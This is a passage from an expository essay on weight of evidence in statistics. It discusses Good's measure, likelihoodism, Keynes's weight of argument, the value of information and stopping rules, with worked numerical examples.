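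Good replied that the two hypotheses were not equivalent before the first trial and had different odds. The evidence raised the odds of one from 1/19 to 1/9 and lowered the odds of the other from 1 to 1/9, so the final odds agree, as they should.

This reply shows that the measure is consistent, but accepting it means conceding that the weight alone cannot justify a belief. Demanding more weight would not help. Suppose that the first trial succeeds 1% of the time, the second succeeds 90% of the time, and both succeed 0.1% of the time. A success in the first trial then provides 20.5 db for "both succeed" and 19.1 db against "the second succeeds", although both hypotheses end with a probability of 0.1. A rule that accepted or rejected hypotheses at 19 db would accept "both succeed" and reject "the second succeeds".

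The difference measure has the same feature. In the original example, it is +0.05 for "both succeed" and −0.40 for "the second succeeds". Seidenfeld's objection therefore applies to any rule that bases belief on how much a probability has changed instead of on the final probability. Good never proposed such a rule. He answered Seidenfeld's question by saying that we should add the weight of evidence to the initial log-odds to get the final log-odds, then combine these with utilities (how good or bad the possible outcomes are) to decide what to do.

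### Royall's three questions

Richard Royall distinguished three questions: what the evidence supports, what we should believe, and what we should do. Tokhadze (2022), in *Likelihoodism and Guidance for Belief*, illustrates them with a patient, Eve, who tests positive for a skin disease. The test is positive for 95% of people who have the disease and 5% of those who do not, so the result supports the hypothesis that she has it over the hypothesis that she does not by a factor of 19, or 12.8 db, which answers the first question. If only 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, the initial log-odds are −40.0 db and the final log-odds are −27.2 db, or odds of about 1 to 526, so we should believe that Eve probably does not have the disease.

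The third question also depends on the treatment. Let C be the harm of treating a healthy person and L the harm of leaving an ill one untreated. Treating Eve does less expected harm than not treating her if

P(H|E) × L > P(not-H|E) × C

which means that the odds that she is ill must exceed C/L. In terms of weight of evidence, the doctor should treat her if

W(H:E) > log(C/L) − initial log-odds

If leaving the disease untreated is 1,000 times as harmful as treating a healthy person, the right-hand side is −30 + 40, or 10 db, so the test result of 12.8 db is enough to justify treating Eve. If it is only 100 times as harmful, the doctor needs 20 db and should not treat her on this evidence. The same evidence thus leads to different actions, although Eve is probably healthy in both cases.

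Good kept these questions apart too, because he thought a weight of evidence should depend on probabilities and not on utilities. As a Bayesian, he could supply the initial odds that the second and third questions require. Likelihoodists use initial odds only when those odds have empirical support, which is missing for deep scientific theories. In such cases, Elliott Sober advises us to "change the subject" from what to believe to what the evidence supports.

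The philosopher Gregory Gandenberger considers this too little for a scientific method. In *Why I Am Not a Likelihoodist* (2016), he argues that there is no good way to use likelihoodist assessments of evidence to guide beliefs or actions without prior probabilities. An earlier version, *Why I Am Not a Methodological Likelihoodist* (2014), states minimal requirements for a rule for choosing which hypotheses to commit to, and proves that no rule using likelihoods alone meets them.

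Gandenberger argues against the principle that some fixed factor is always enough for believing one hypothesis over another. Tokhadze explains the argument with a machine that holds ten numbered tickets and selects some, all or none of them. It either selects at random, giving each ticket a 50% chance, or follows a rule that selects the same set every time. On its first run it selects tickets 0, 4, 6 and 8. This result was certain if the rule was to select exactly those tickets, and had a probability of 1/1,024 if the selection was random. It therefore favours that rule over random selection by a factor of 1,024, or 30.1 db. But some rule would have fitted equally well whatever the machine selected, so it would be absurd to conclude that the machine is following one. Whatever factor a likelihoodist chooses, a machine with enough tickets will exceed it on its first run.

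A likelihoodist can accept the factor of 1,024 as a correct answer to the first question, as Royall did with the trick deck. The example shows only that the second question needs a separate answer.

Tokhadze replies that the threshold can vary from one pair of hypotheses to another. If the threshold for the machine is slightly above 1,024, one run is not enough, but a second run with the same four tickets brings the factor to 1,024², or about a million, and justifies belief in the rule. Tokhadze bases the threshold on the ratio of the two initial probabilities, which we can sometimes estimate without knowing how probable either hypothesis is. For example, scientists might judge from the simplicity and scope of two theories that they are about equally plausible, even if they cannot list all the alternatives. Any likelihood ratio above 1 would then make the favoured theory more probable than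 its rival.

In one of Tokhadze's examples, brain scans showed more activity in regions associated with emotion when people considered pushing someone off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley than when they considered diverting it with a switch. The scans favour the hypothesis that people judge the two cases differently because pushing provokes more emotion, over the hypothesis that they apply a single moral rule to both. If the two explanations were about equally plausible beforehand, the first is now more probable. Tokhadze accepts that the method sometimes fails. If a divine designer and a vast collection of universes would explain equally well why the constants of physics permit life, the evidence does not settle people's disagreement about the relative plausibility of the two hypotheses.

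Tokhadze's proposal requires less than a full set of prior probabilities, but it does not derive beliefs from likelihoods alone. The threshold for the ticket machine shows this. As with the trick decks, the possible rules must share the initial probability of rule-following. If that is 1/2, each of the 1,024 rules starts out 1/1,024 as probable as random choice. The first run therefore only makes the fitting rule as probable as random choice, and the second makes it 1,024 times as probable. A likelihoodist who accepts this reasoning has adopted the version of Good's rule for comparing two rivals. Comparing two hypotheses is also not always enough to decide how to act. The emotional explanation may be more probable than the single moral rule but less probable than some third explanation, so a researcher deciding whether to rely on it needs to know more than which of the two is more probable.

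In *Two Principles of Evidence and Their Implications* (2015), Gandenberger describes the choice between the schools of statistics as a conflict between three things we would like a method to do: reflect what the data mean as evidence, guide belief or action directly, and use nothing that lacks a basis in evidence. Significance tests fail the first aim because they violate the likelihood principle, likelihoodism fails the second, and Bayesian methods fail the third because they use priors. He favours wider use of Bayesian methods despite that defect. Both likelihoodists and Bayesians can use Good's measure, but only Bayesians can use it to reach a decision.

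### Keynes's weight of argument

Seidenfeld's other question, about when to stop inquiring, came from John Maynard Keynes, who used "weight" in a different sense. Keynes held in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) that relevant new evidence may raise or lower the probability of a conclusion but always increases the weight of the argument for it. In his metaphor, weight measures the sum of the favourable and unfavourable evidence, while probability measures the difference between them.

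Two contradictory witnesses show how Keynes's weight differs from Good's. If Ann reports that the car was green and Ben independently reports that it was blue, the weights of evidence for green are +6.0 and −6.0 db. Good's total is zero, the same as if neither had said anything. Keynes's weight has grown, because we now have two relevant reports where we had none.

Keynes also held that an argument for a conclusion has the same weight as the argument for its denial, whereas Good's weight changes sign. The arguments for two conclusions also have equal weight in Keynes's sense if our information makes the conclusions equivalent. So after the first success in Seidenfeld's example, "both succeed" and "the second succeeds" have the same Keynesian weight. Keynes's concept avoids the conflict that troubled Seidenfeld, but only because it has no direction, so we cannot use it to decide which of two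 conclusions to believe.

Keynes denied that weight, in his sense, was the same as precision. Suppose a quantity has a value from 5 to 9, with the lower values more probable, and we then learn that it must be 5, 8 or 9. We have more evidence, but the remaining values may be more spread out than before. He also thought we can compare the weights of two arguments only in certain cases, most clearly when both have the same conclusion and one uses all of the other's evidence and more.

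Good called Keynes's weight "at least a crummy concept" compared with his own. He compared putting all the evidence in one scale, whichever way it points, to weighing the documents on which it is printed. He argued that in ordinary English the weight of evidence favours one side, so the phrase must refer to the balance. He suggested that anyone who still wanted a number for Keynes's weight could add the absolute values of the weights of the separate pieces of evidence. Ann's and Ben's conflicting reports would then contribute 12.0 db.

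The total of the absolute values depends on how we divide the evidence. Suppose an urn holds two balls, each black or white according to the toss of a coin, and the hypothesis is that a ball drawn at random will be white. Learning that at least one ball is white gives 3.0 db for the hypothesis. Then learning that at least one is black gives 3.0 db against it. The absolute values add up to 6.0 db. But if we learn from a single report that there is one ball of each colour, the weight of that report is zero and so is its absolute value, although we have learned the same thing. Good's method therefore needs a rule for what counts as a separate piece of evidence.

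Keynes used a similar urn to show that weight and probability differ. The probability of drawing a white ball is 1/2 whether we know that the colours are equally common or have no idea of the proportions, but the argument has more weight in the first case. Peden (2018), in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'*, says that there is still no accepted way to formalise weight, and develops a proposal by the philosopher Henry Kyburg to measure it by how imprecise the probability is. Learning the urn's proportions could then increase the weight by narrowing the range of probabilities, even if the range stays centred on 1/2.

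### Why gather more evidence?

Keynes hoped that weight might matter for decisions but was unsure whether it had much practical importance. It seemed to him that we should increase the weight of our arguments by collecting information, but that at some point more information is no longer worth the trouble. He could find no principle for identifying this point and called the question "a very confusing problem".

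Expected utility supplies such a principle. In *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note unpublished when he died in 1930, Ramsey (1990) proved that free information is never expected to make a decision worse. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, reports that the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931 and that Good proved the general result in 1967. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why we should prefer a probability based on more evidence when one based on less may be equally correct relative to that evidence.

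The proof compares deciding now with deciding after an experiment. Let A be the action that seems best now. After each possible result, we could still choose A, so the best action given that result has at least as high an expected utility as A. Averaged over the results, waiting therefore has at least as high an expected utility as choosing A now. It has a higher one if some possible result would make another action better than A. Good treated looking up evidence we already have as another such experiment, so it is worth doing if the cost is negligible.

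The theorem assumes that the person will update on the result by Bayes's theorem and then choose the best action. It also measures the benefit by that person's own probabilities. Good later showed that someone else with different probabilities may expect the new information to harm that person.

When information has a price, the same calculation tells us how much to pay. Suppose that a patient has a disease with probability 0.3. Treating a healthy patient does 1 unit of harm, and leaving an ill one untreated does 2. Without a test, the expected harm is 0.7 with treatment and 0.6 without it, so the doctor should not treat. Now suppose that a test is right 80% of the time, whether or not the patient is ill. If the doctor treats only after a positive result, there are two ways to go wrong:

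- The patient is healthy but tests positive, with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The expected harm from this error is 0.14 × 1 = 0.14.
- The patient is ill but tests negative, with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The expected harm from this error is 0.06 × 2 = 0.12.

The total is 0.26, so the test reduces expected harm by 0.34 and is worth doing if it costs less than that.

### Expected weight as a substitute for utility

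This calculation requires utilities, which are often hard to estimate. A codebreaker in 1941 could hardly have said how much one more correct alignment was worth to the war effort. Good pointed out that when Turing judged the value of Banburismus by its expected weight of evidence, he was treating weight of evidence as if it were a utility. Good called weight of evidence a "quasi-utility", an additive substitute for utility that we can calculate from probabilities alone. In a 1960 paper, he had suggested using a measure of corroboration, such as weight of evidence, to choose between experiments when utilities are hard to judge.

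Expected weight has some of the properties we would want from such a substitute. The expected weight in favour of the true hypothesis is never negative, so the measure never counts free evidence as harmful, and the expected weights of independent experiments add. But it can rank a less useful experiment higher. Suppose the car is equally likely to be green or blue, and an investigator will accuse the owner of a green car only if the odds for green reach 20 to 1. The investigator can question one witness like Ann or order the same paint test as before, which seldom finds green traces but provides strong evidence when it does. The witness provides an average of 3.6 db in favour of the truth, and the paint test only about 1.0 db. Yet only the paint test can lead to an accusation, because finding green paint would raise the odds to 100 to 1, while the witness can raise them only to 4 to 1.

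Good therefore advised experimenters to consider the whole distribution of the weight of evidence, especially its variance, as well as the average. He said that weight of evidence, like money, is not an exact substitute for utility.

### When to stop

Because of the same limitation, expected weight alone is not enough to decide when to stop inquiring. In the medical example, every test has an expected weight of 3.6 db if the results are independent given the patient's condition, but the practical value of another test depends on what the doctor already knows.

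| Results so far | Probability of disease | Expected weight of the next test (db) | Reduction in expected harm from the next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 3.6 | 0.34 |
| One positive | 0.63 | 3.6 | 0.04 |
| One negative | 0.10 | 3.6 | 0 |

After one negative result, one more test is useless because even a positive result would only return the probability to 0.30, and the doctor should still not treat at that level. Two more tests could change the decision if both were positive. Someone who tried only to maximise the total expected weight would keep testing forever, since each test adds the same amount on average. To weigh that amount against the cost of the test, the doctor would have to decide how much a deciban is worth, which requires a judgement about utility. Keynes's weight does not solve the problem either, because it grows with every relevant test, including those that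 cannot affect the decision.

In his reply to Seidenfeld, Good accepted that "diminishing returns set in" once the weight of evidence is large enough, and that how much is enough depends on the initial probability and the utilities. His example was a judge who bangs down the gavel when the odds of guilt or innocence reach a million to one. The judge stops because further evidence is not worth the time it would take to obtain, even though its expected weight is still positive.

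Seidenfeld allowed that in special cases the stopping rule might depend only on the weights. One such case has two simple hypotheses, independent observations of the same kind, a fixed loss for each observation, and no limit on their number. The best policy is then to keep adding the weights of evidence until the log-odds reach an upper or a lower limit. The investigator can use the running total to decide when to stop, but only after using the losses from observation and error to set the limits.
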